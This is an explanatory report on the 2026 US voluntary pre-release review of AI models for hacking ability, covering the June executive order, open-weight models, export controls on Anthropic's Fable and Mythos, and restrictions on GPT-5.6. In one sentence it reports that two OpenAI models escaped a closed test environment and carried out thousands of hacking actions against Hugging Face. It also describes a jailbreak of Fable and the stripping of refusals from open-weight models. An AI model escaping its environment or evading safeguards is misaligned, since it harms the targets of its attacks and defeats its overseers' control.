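# The White House plan to check open-weight AI models for hacking ability before release

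## The reported plan and the terms needed to follow it

In August 2026 a White House official told WIRED that the US government would extend its review of new AI models' hacking abilities to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, once they match systems such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The review is voluntary and takes place before a model's release. Earlier that month, officials had told AI companies that it would not apply to American open-weight models. The plan would reverse or at least soften that position, as PYMNTS noted in *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026). The White House had published no rule for open-weight models at that point. Darth Sahara's Russian-language account of 16 August, *Белый дом готовит проверки открытых ИИ-моделей до релиза* (2026), noted that neither the criteria nor the procedure for taking part was public.

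The review is based on Executive Order 14409 (the June order), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The review's working rules are in a separate document, the framework. A White House official said the framework was complete by 1 August, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. The administration briefed selected companies on it and withheld the text from everyone else. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) discussed what outsiders could not tell about it. Most of what the public knows about the treatment of open-weight models, including the August plan, therefore comes from people who attended the briefings or from officials talking to reporters.

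### Open-weight, closed and open-source models

A trained language model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights little by little until the model's output is useful. Running the model means using these fixed weights in a huge calculation on a user's text. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, describes them as "the sequence of numerical values that control the output of the model". Anyone with the file of weights and enough computing power can run the model.

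OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their leading models without releasing the weights. A customer sends text to a server run by the company or a partner and gets text back. Models offered this way are called closed models. The developer of an open-weight model puts the weights online. Microsoft (2026), in an open letter supporting such models, defines them as ones that "anyone can download, inspect, modify, and run on their own infrastructure". The developer chooses whether a model is open or closed, and the model's design doesn't determine that choice. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, for instance, is closed, but according to MacCarthy the company planned in August to release the weights of a newer version, Muse Spark 1.2.

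People often call open-weight models "open source", but programmers usually use the term more strictly. Open-source software comes with its source code and permission to use, change and share it. For an AI model, the closest equivalent to source code would include the training data and the programs that turned the data into weights. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) explains that a developer can publish the weights but keep the data and programs private, though it adds that open-weight models count as open source in a broad sense. Someone who downloads such a model can alter it but cannot rebuild it from scratch or find out for certain what went into it.

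The administration does not use "open source" and "open weight" consistently. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 put the two terms side by side in a section heading, according to the Open Source Initiative's *White House releases AI Action Plan, includes Open Source*. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said he wanted to "build US open source" in an interview quoted in Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*, and he seems to have meant the whole category of open models. The distinction could matter because people briefed on the framework said that it covers "closed-source" models, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Read strictly, that phrase would include an open-weight model whose training code is private. The same people said that the framework leaves out open models, so the strict reading is presumably not intended, but nobody can check without the text. For hacking, the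 weights are what matters, because they are enough to run the model even if the training data is never released.

The difference between closed and open-weight models matters most after release. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, recounts that the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in June, and the public lost access to both. The models could be withdrawn because customers used them on servers, where access could be cut off. If Anthropic had published the weights, it could have taken down its download page, but copies already downloaded in other countries would have kept working. Anthropic also couldn't have monitored how people used those copies, whereas the operator of a closed model can log requests, notice an account that is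 probing a bank's network, and shut the account down.

MacCarthy thinks people make too much of this, because users have to get the weights from a platform such as Hugging Face, where developers share models, or run them on computers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and a US ban could reach all of those companies. That is a fair point about new downloads by ordinary businesses, but a ban would do much less about copies people already hold. MacCarthy also accepts that facilities and customers outside US jurisdiction remain a problem. The proposed remedy is international cooperation, particularly with China.

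Publishing the weights also weakens a model's safeguards, the measures that stop it from helping with harmful requests. Some safeguards are in the weights, because the developer has trained the model to refuse. Others run on the company's servers, including filters that scan requests and answers, and monitoring of accounts. A user who downloads the weights does not get the filters or monitoring and can train away the refusals, in some cases within minutes, according to MacCarthy. MacCarthy describes a test in which Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese open-weight model without its safeguards how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic. The model answered, which is good evidence that the refusal was gone but does not show whether the answer would have worked.

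MacCarthy points out that customers can also strip safeguards from closed models, by fine-tuning (further training on examples of the customer's choice) or by distillation (training a second model on the first one's answers). But both methods normally start with requests to the company's servers, so the company, unlike the publisher of an open-weight model, has a chance to notice and refuse.

### What hacking ability means

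The June order uses the term "advanced cyber capabilities", which means skill at breaking into computers. Suppose a hospital's booking program reserves memory for a 64-character name but never checks how much a visitor types. Security specialists call such a flaw a vulnerability. An attacker first has to find it, usually by reading a lot of code or by feeding the program strange input until it crashes.

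Most crashes are of no use to an attacker. To take advantage of this one, the attacker needs an exploit, which here is an input precisely built so that the surplus characters overwrite the part of memory that determines what the program does next. If it works, the program starts carrying out the attacker's instructions. But the attacker still has only a foothold on one web server, and the patient records are elsewhere. Reaching them may take a second flaw that gives the attacker an administrator's rights, then a password left in a file, then a login to another machine. When one exploit opens the way for the next, specialists call the sequence an exploit chain. The whole series of steps that reaches the records is an intrusion.

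AI agents are models that act on their own over many steps instead of answering a single question. They suit long tasks because they do not get bored. Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that two of OpenAI's models escaped a closed test environment in July and breached Hugging Face, whose later analysis counted 17,600 hacking actions by the models on the internet between 9 and 13 July. The count is better evidence of persistence than of skill, because it does not show how many of the actions achieved anything.

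Defenders routinely do all of this too. The hospital's security staff want to find the flaw before anybody else does. They may write an exploit for it themselves, because a team with hundreds of reported bugs has to decide which to fix first, and a working exploit shows that a bug is dangerous. They follow the chain to its end to learn which single repair would break it. *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing* (Jungco, 2026) lists vulnerability research, exploit validation and exploit-chain development as the uses of GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model that OpenAI offers only to defenders it has vetted. Jungco adds that general-purpose models often refuse these jobs. They refuse because a request to test an exploit looks much the same whoever types it, so a safeguard that stops attackers will also stop much defensive work unless the developer knows who is asking.

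Developers have responded to this by controlling who gets a model and when. Anthropic allowed about 40 organisations to use Mythos, while OpenAI released one version of its advanced models with stricter safeguards and another with fewer for companies that apply, as Axios reported in *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026). OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) argues that defenders should have the strongest models first because attackers will use AI at growing speed and scale. OpenAI has an interest in this conclusion because it sells those models, but the argument does not depend on that interest. Defenders have to find a flaw, write a patch and persuade thousands of organisations to install it, and an attacker can exploit the flaw at any one that has not.

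The June order provides for a similar head start for trusted partners, organisations that get a powerful model before the public does, mainly to strengthen their defences. The developer of a closed model can extend this period by widening access gradually, and can restrict access again if something goes wrong. Once an open model's weights are online, attackers and defenders can download the same file on the same day, so any head start has to come before release.

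### The government bodies involved

Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review, according to Axios, and no single agency runs it. The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), which Cairncross heads, is the White House office for cybersecurity policy. In June it joined the White House's science office in asking OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, as Axios reported in *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). When the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the review framework's text and related records, ONCD replied that all 30 records it had found were exempt from release, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026).

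The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Department of War, gathers foreign intelligence from electronic communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks, so it has experience with both hacking and defending against it. Under the White House's June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the NSA's director determines which models are "covered frontier models", those whose hacking ability passes a threshold that the government sets using classified tests. The director must first consult ONCD and several other offices.

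The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, defends civilian federal networks and works with the operators of critical infrastructure. In the June order, Trump told CISA to make it easier for operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get defensive tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

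The secretary of the Treasury, the US finance ministry, shares responsibility for the framework with the NSA and CISA. The secretary also leads a clearinghouse in which government and industry coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. Trump gave no reason in the order for putting the Treasury in charge of the clearinghouse.

The Commerce Department is involved through its standards agency and its control over exports. The agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, has a consulting role in the framework and houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's AI testing unit. About a month before Trump signed the order, CAISI had agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, with some of the work in classified settings, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). The order does not name CAISI,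 so its formal role in the review is unclear. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed the June export controls on Anthropic, Axios' *AI+ Government* reported. Such controls give the department a way to compel companies, which it lacks under the voluntary review.

### Timeline, 2026

- April: Anthropic announces Mythos, the model that prompted the June order, according to the Center for American Progress.
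- 5 May: CAISI announces testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.
- 2 June: Trump signs the June order, which provides for a voluntary review of up to 30 days.
- 12 June: The Commerce Department places export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models.
- 26 June: OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request; officials clear a wide release by 8 July.
- 4 August: Officials brief selected companies on the framework, which leaves out open-weight models, Axios reports.
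- 12 August: WIRED reports the plan to bring in open-weight models once they reach the GPT-5.6 level.
- 30 October: ONCD declines to release any of its 30 records on the framework, Bot Mutiny reports.

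## How the voluntary 30-day review was created, April to June 2026

Trump's second administration at first opposed this kind of oversight. On his first day back in office, Trump revoked a Biden-era order that required AI developers to send the government the results of their own safety tests, as Axios recalled in *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models*. By June 2026, mainly in response to one company's model, he had signed an order inviting developers to let the government test their models.

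### Mythos and the change of mind

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and had worked out how to exploit many of them without human steering. In one case it combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine. Maintainers had already patched the flaws that Anthropic described in detail, which is decent evidence that those flaws were real.

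Anthropic gave the model, for defensive use, to large companies including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It warned that such abilities would soon spread, "potentially beyond actors who are committed to deploying them safely". It was already discussing the model with US officials.

This was awkward for the government, because a private company had a tool that could break into almost anything and had chosen who got it first. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, said a handful of US companies could now decide which infrastructure operators, and even which foreign countries, would be secure. Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which share intelligence closely with the United States, got access to Mythos only in the week of the June order.

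Around the end of April, ONCD held two meetings about the danger, one with technology and cybersecurity companies and one with trade groups. It was also discussing a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of AI used by federal, state and local government. One of Axios' sources said this plan predated Mythos, so the model probably sped up a change that some officials already wanted. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, went further and suggested licensing AI models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. The industry and other parts of the White House objected, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*.

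Officials disagreed about what to do. LaCasse's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity* summarises a Politico report that described three camps. David Sacks, who had stepped down as White House AI czar in March but still advised Trump, wanted as little interference with companies as possible. War Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted tighter restrictions on models like Mythos because he feared foreign adversaries would turn them into weapons. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles took a position between the two, wanting companies to voluntarily give the government a first look at their models. The June order is close to what Bessent and Wiles wanted.

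### The testing agreements of May

The Commerce Department acted first, when CAISI agreed on 5 May to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had had similar agreements since 2024, which the department had also renegotiated.

Developers often give CAISI a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. This helps in measuring hacking ability, because if a model refuses to write an exploit, the tester can't tell whether it could have written one. Experts from other agencies can take part in the testing. By 5 May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that developers had not yet released.

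Voluntary testing before release was therefore already running when Trump signed the June order. But the government had no formal threshold for deciding which models needed special handling, and no agreed role in choosing who got early access to them. *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026) notes that the testing agreements covered the leading developers of closed models. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) adds that the original agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

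### The draft that Trump would not sign

On Wednesday 20 May the White House invited the heads of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign an executive order the next afternoon. It cancelled the ceremony about three hours before the start, when some executives were already in the air, according to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026). Trump told reporters that he disliked parts of the order, did not want to endanger the country's lead over China, and thought the order "could have been a blocker" (Insurance Journal, *Trump Postpones Signing AI Security Order Over Parts He Disliked*, 2026).

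Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg all spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Only Sacks's argument is known in any detail. According to Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, he reportedly told Trump that companies were already cooperating, that a federal review could slow them down and help China, and that a voluntary scheme might one day become mandatory. Gizmodo also cites another explanation, from Politico, that several chief executives could not come and would have sent deputies.

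Some other objections were practical. A technology industry source asked Axios why the Treasury should lead the search for software flaws, a job normally done by CISA and the standards agency NIST. The source also wondered whether a company that shared a model with the US government for up to 90 days could meanwhile share it with allied countries that wanted to run their own safety tests. Ninety days is also a long time in this industry. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, who pointed to a recent three-month stretch in which companies released six models. Frazier and Rozenshtein doubted that CAISI had enough staff to review that many models, but they still thought the order's benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

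Trump was also under pressure to make testing of advanced models mandatory, as Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives had urged days before the planned ceremony. Wiles, Bessent and Cairncross then revived the order, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. Executives at several of the largest AI companies helped by telling the administration that their models would only become more powerful, so it could not delay a decision forever. Officials worked through the weekend, met on Monday 1 June with Sacks on the phone, and got Trump's approval that night. He signed the order the next day, without a ceremony.

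### What changed between May and June

The signed order differs very little from the May draft, which Gizmodo published in full. The lobbying firm BGR found two notable differences, both in section 3, which deals with the review. The signed order reduced the government's maximum access to a model from 90 days to 30, and it replaced the director of NIST with the Commerce Secretary on the list of officials to consult. The rest are minor wording changes, such as "Federal Government" for "U.S. Government".

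Adding the Commerce Secretary looks like a formality, since NIST is part of the Commerce Department and the secretary is to act through the same director as before. But lawyers at Wilson Sonsini take it as a reminder that a president can demand information from companies about technology that matters to national security. Under Biden, the Commerce Department used the Defense Production Act, a law that gives presidents wide powers over industry, to require such information from AI developers.

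The cut from 90 days to 30 matters more. Sacks called it a "game changer" because it would let companies take part "without delaying new model releases", according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026). Presumably a developer can fit one month of government testing into its own final checks, but hardly three. Industry had reportedly asked for 14 days. Sean Cooksey of BGR, formerly counsel to Vice President Vance, thought Sacks had won the battle over delay but "lost the war when practically the same document was signed anyway".

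The May draft was already voluntary and had the same clause ruling out mandatory licensing, word for word, as the order Trump signed in June, so neither was a concession that got him to sign. Sacks and Ryan Baasch, an official at the National Economic Council, may well have pushed for the clause at some stage, and Sacks may well have secured a voluntary scheme when others wanted a compulsory one, as a source told Axios (*Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, 2026).

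### Section 3, clause by clause

Section 3 makes the Treasury Secretary, the War Secretary (through the director of the NSA) and the Homeland Security Secretary (through the director of CISA) jointly responsible. They must consult the White House chief of staff (through the National Cyber Director), the president's science adviser and the Commerce Secretary. They had 60 days, until 1 August, to produce a classified benchmarking process and a voluntary framework.

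Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security called this arrangement a "three-headed hydra" and expected friction. Frazier and Rozenshtein suggest that the Treasury was included because of Bessent's large part in AI policy after Mythos. In *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, written with Nguyen, Matthew Ferren suggests that the department may be one of the few with enough capacity left. CISA had lost about a third of its staff since 2025.

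Under clause (a), the lead officials develop and maintain the classified benchmarking process and determine the threshold for a covered frontier model. The order doesn't define the threshold or the "advanced cyber capabilities" the tests are to measure. The director of the NSA has the final say, but must consult the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the director of CISA and, as appropriate, other people from the Department of War. The Commerce Secretary is not among the officials the director must consult, so the June change gave the secretary no stated part in setting the threshold.

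The sentence that gives the NSA director this power can be read narrowly, as covering only where the threshold is set. Wilson Sonsini and Tillipman read it as also covering decisions about individual models, which is more practical because the order names nobody else to make them. The officials are to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company has no right to see how its model did.

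Tillipman and Remler both think CAISI should have had a larger role, since it already had the experience and the agreements. A week after the signing, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while they put the order into effect, though it continued testing. The case for the NSA is that it specialises in hacking and much of what it knows about threats is secret. Tillipman accepts this, and also accepts that the test questions must stay secret, because developers could otherwise train models to pass. But she objects to keeping the standard itself secret, and proposes a public one run by CAISI, with the NSA supplying a confidential annex.

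James Sanders, also of the Center for a New American Security, sees a problem with any threshold. If the NSA leaves it fixed, a growing share of models will exceed it as more developers catch up. If the NSA raises it as the best models improve, the review will cover only the newest and strongest, and a model that would have caused alarm in April could later go unreviewed. This choice may largely determine whether open-weight models are reviewed, because they tend to reach a given level of ability some months after the best closed models.

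Under clause (b), the framework is to offer developers three things. One is the option to ask the government whether a model still in development is a covered frontier model. Wilson Sonsini points out that the order sets no deadline for the answer, and Chilukuri points out that it sets no procedure for handling a disagreement. Tillipman notes that nothing in the text requires the NSA to wait for a developer's request before making its decision.

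The developer can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days, subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. These would have to stop a foreign spy from stealing the model from a government computer, an official from leaking it, and an agency from using it for anything other than the review. The order leaves all the details to the framework and does not define "access". Wilson Sonsini writes of "a pre-release copy" in government hands, but a developer could perhaps comply by letting officials send requests to a model on the developer's own servers, which would be much less risky for the company.

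Finally, the developer can work with the government to choose the trusted partners that get the model early. The stated purposes are secure innovation and stronger cybersecurity for critical infrastructure such as power, water and banking. There are no criteria for choosing partners, and no rule on whether they can include foreign allies or the developer's commercial rivals. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that this could create a privileged tier of companies with early access to the best models. For example, a bank with a month's early access to a flaw-finding model could fix its systems before its competitors get the model.

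The review applies only to models that a developer intends to release. Sanders notes that companies also use new models internally, including for research, and that the review does not cover that use. A company could respond to the review by keeping its strongest models in-house for longer.

Under clause (c), nothing in section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models.

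### What the 30 days come before

Many news reports said the government would test models for up to 30 days before their public release. These included Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models* (2026) and WIRED's coverage. Ropes & Gray, Wilson Sonsini and the Congressional Research Service instead say the 30 days come before release to trusted partners.

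Under the White House's official text, developers may give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before a planned release "to other trusted partners". The May draft had the same phrase, but with 90 days. The word "other" suggests that the drafters also counted the government as a trusted partner, so the government would get access first, then selected partners, then the public.

Suppose a developer gives the government access to a model on 1 September and plans to give it to a group of banks and software companies on 1 October. The 30 days end on 1 October, but the public might get the model on 2 October or in December, because the order doesn't set how long these partners have it first. The press version is correct only if the developer skips the partner stage or begins it on the day of the public launch. The total wait can therefore be much longer than the "30-day review" in the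 headlines. It can also be shorter, since "up to 30 days" is a maximum, and a developer that offered the government one week would still comply with the order.

### Open-weight models in the text

The order does not distinguish between open-weight and closed models, and it doesn't use either term or "open source". Section 3 applies to "AI models" and "AI developers" in general, and hacking ability is the only criterion for a covered frontier model. The no-licensing clause covers "development, publication, release, or distribution", which is broad enough to include both companies that sell access to their models and companies that post the weights online.

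Trump's order did not exclude open-weight models, so the exclusion that companies heard about in August must have come from the officials who wrote the framework. The administration would not need a new order to include those models.

The gap was foreseeable in June. Soon after the signing, Ferren wrote that researchers had already used open-weight systems to reproduce Mythos-style reasoning about software flaws, and that other models might soon match the hacking abilities of those under review. He thought there might therefore be little time to build defences.

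Sacks described the order more narrowly, saying officials had agreed that it should cover only models that are "a meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", such as Mythos, and not routine updates. The order's text does not include that test. The test would also suit open-weight models poorly, because an open-weight model that matches the best closed model from a few months earlier does not advance the field as a whole, even though it gives many more people access to the same capabilities. Sacks's test might therefore exempt a model that a fixed threshold would cover.

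### Whether "voluntary" is accurate

The order makes the review legally voluntary, with no penalty for developers that refuse. Senator Bernie Sanders complained that it "does almost nothing to protect Americans" for that reason, as quoted by Lennett (2026) in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The Congressional Research Service noted that the scheme would have gaps if major developers stayed out. But Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also quoted by Lennett, calls the voluntarism a "continuing fiction".

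Tillipman makes the most detailed argument on Thierer's side, which is about government contracts. The big AI developers already sell to the federal government and want to sell more. An agency buying an AI system could give extra credit to bidders whose models have been through the review, then require the review once most bidders have done it. Neither step needs a new law. Contractors often pass such requirements on to their suppliers, so a developer could come under pressure to join the review without signing a federal contract.

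There are precedents for what Tillipman described. FedRAMP, a programme for checking the security of cloud services, began as guidance to agencies on how to approve them. Companies soon needed it in practice to sell cloud services to the government, and Congress later wrote it into law. A closer precedent is the presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, in which Trump told defence and intelligence agencies to end contracts, where lawful, with companies that show a pattern of acting against its AI policies. But Tillipman was describing what could happen, since the framework did not yet exist when she wrote on 23 June and no contract could have required a company to follow it.

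Fear of blame is another reason to take part. If a developer skips the review and criminals then use its model to shut down a hospital, anyone suing the company would ask why it had not done what its competitors did. Ropes & Gray warn that voluntary schemes with wide participation tend to turn into a standard of care, the level of caution a court expects of a reasonable company. Companies may also fear the government. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that developers know they could face legal and financial retaliation if they release a model against officials' wishes. They had seen an example in February, when the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop contract limits on using its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

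The administration replied on the day of the signing. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* stressed the no-licensing clause and denied that the government was "picking winners and losers". The White House science office wrote that it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models" and called such oversight overreach that would chill innovation and free speech. Sacks acknowledged that the scheme might grow into an "FDA for AI" but said the order "expressly forbids" a licensing regime.

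That goes further than clause (c), which only prevents anyone from reading section 3 as permission to create licences. The clause does not forbid an agency from restricting a model under another power, and section 5 expressly preserves agencies' existing legal powers. Wilson Sonsini pointed out that the clause does not mention export controls, and thought a model designated for its hacking ability would be a strong candidate for them.

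The companies raised few objections. OpenAI said within days that it would give the government early access, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the order "gets the balance right". Anthropic called it an important step. Ferren expected the leading US developers to take part "if only to forestall more invasive regulation later", and they also had federal business to protect. The pressure to take part is probably weaker on a developer that gives its weights away and has no federal customers, and weaker still on one based abroad. "Voluntary" may be a fairly accurate description of the review for such developers, but it was less accurate for Anthropic and OpenAI, because officials began restricting their releases before the framework was due on 1 August.

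## Releases restricted before the review had rules, June and July 2026

Within four weeks of the June order, officials had restricted three closed models: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The framework did not exist yet, so they invoked export law against Anthropic and asked OpenAI to restrict its model's release.

### The directive to Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which run on the same model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to everyone, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected defenders, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company had already done much of what the June order invites developers to do. The US government had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend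 access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had also told officials about the launch several times and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

Two days after the launch, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a jailbreak its researchers had found for Fable. A jailbreak is a way of wording requests so that a model does something its safeguards should block. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to Axios' source at Anthropic, the government called at 1 p.m. to say the company had ninety minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and gave no details. The Commerce Department's letter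 arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

Accounts differ on when the ninety minutes began. The Decoder counts them from the letter, while Fortune (2026) confirms the length but gives no starting time. Axios got its account from someone at Anthropic, so it is probably more reliable. According to Axios, the deadline passed at 2:30 p.m. with the models still running, and Anthropic withdrew them only after it had a legal order.

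In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, and threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports, citing a US official, that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Lutnick that night and said the models would have to go offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

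The two sides still disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. Amazon's researchers had got Fable to find several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic later gave the same tasks to weaker models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tried could write the same exploit code. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, said the researchers had asked only what defenders normally ask.

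*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises a very different account from Sacks, who said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak or pull the model. Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had an obvious interest in the result, but it named the models, so others can repeat the test. Cybersecurity experts also told the administration in an open letter that other leading models had the same weakness. If they are right, an attacker who lost access to Fable on 12 June could have done the same work with another leading model.

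### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell a single company in confidence that it needs a licence for a particular export, effective immediately. The department had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is section 744.22(b), a regulation covering items that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China or Russia. Lutnick applied that regulation to every foreign person in the world, which the law firm calls unprecedented.

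It is also doubtful that using a hosted model counts as an export. When someone in Toronto types a question, a server in the United States computes the answer and sends it back, and the weights stay on the server. The Commerce Department itself advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software on a server was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

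Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds a comparison with ordinary software. Showing a foreigner in the United States a program's source code can count as an export, but giving them the compiled program does not, even though a skilled engineer can work back from it to the source code. The government's best reply is probably that access gradually gives away the technology through distillation. The essay answers that the department's own rules do not treat potential access to a technology as its release.

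Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, is more sympathetic and calls the legal framework plausible on its face. Export rules define technology to include information needed to develop or use controlled items, so a model's answers might qualify if they help someone build hacking tools. But that reasoning would more easily justify controlling particular answers than banning all foreign use.

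In a letter dated 18 June and published by the Office of Representative Liccardo (2026), House members asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice steps in the 2018 act. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026). Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, had sued on 23 June to overturn the directive. Lutnick lifted the controls a week after the suit.

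### How Fable and Mythos came back

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to show that it had already fixed the problem. CAISI and the NSA disagreed and asked for more changes, according to the US official who spoke to Axios.

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 back for organisations on a list attached to his letter, along with their foreign employees. Anthropic described those on the list as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable stayed blocked, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). This arrangement was much like the trusted-partner stage in the June order, except that under the order a developer works with the government to choose the partners. Here a cabinet secretary controlled the list, and Anthropic needed a licence to serve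 any foreign national outside it.

Four days later Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The controls had lasted 18 days. Fable was available to the public again on 1 July.

The main technical change was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks what users ask and what the model answers, and blocks anything that looks dangerous. Anthropic reports that the classifier stops Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocks more harmless coding requests than before, which is a real drawback because Anthropic thought the original technique had exposed only routine defensive work.

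On the day the controls ended, Anthropic also promised publicly to give the government early access to important new models and their safeguards, have its staff work alongside the government's testers, and supply computing power for the tests. Some of these promises continued work Anthropic had been doing for nearly two years. The June order would have made early access voluntary, but Anthropic had negotiated while its best product was off the market.

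### GPT-5.6, customer by customer

The day after the directive, an administration official told Axios that other companies' existing models were not a threat because none surpassed Mythos's level. The official said any model at that level or above would have to go through the administration. OpenAI was about to finish a model that met or came close to that level.

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month and thought it might have to stagger the release. It did not expect officials to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). But its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer", Quartz (2026) reported. According to Axios, ONCD and the White House science office had asked OpenAI to restrict the model, the first time the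 US government had made such a request of an American AI company before a launch.

The limited release of GPT-5.6 began on 26 June, the day Lutnick let Mythos 5 partly return. About 20 companies got the model, which comes in three versions called Sol, Terra and Luna, with Sol the most capable. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI publicly objected to such a process becoming "the long-term default", because restricting access kept the best tools from ordinary users, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. It accepted the arrangement as a short-term step that offered the best route to a wide release while the framework was still being written.

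OpenAI called its case voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's, as Fortune (2026) noted. That is legally correct, since nobody sent OpenAI a letter or demanded a licence. But the Commerce Department had just taken a competitor's models off the market in an afternoon, so it is hard to say how free OpenAI felt to refuse.

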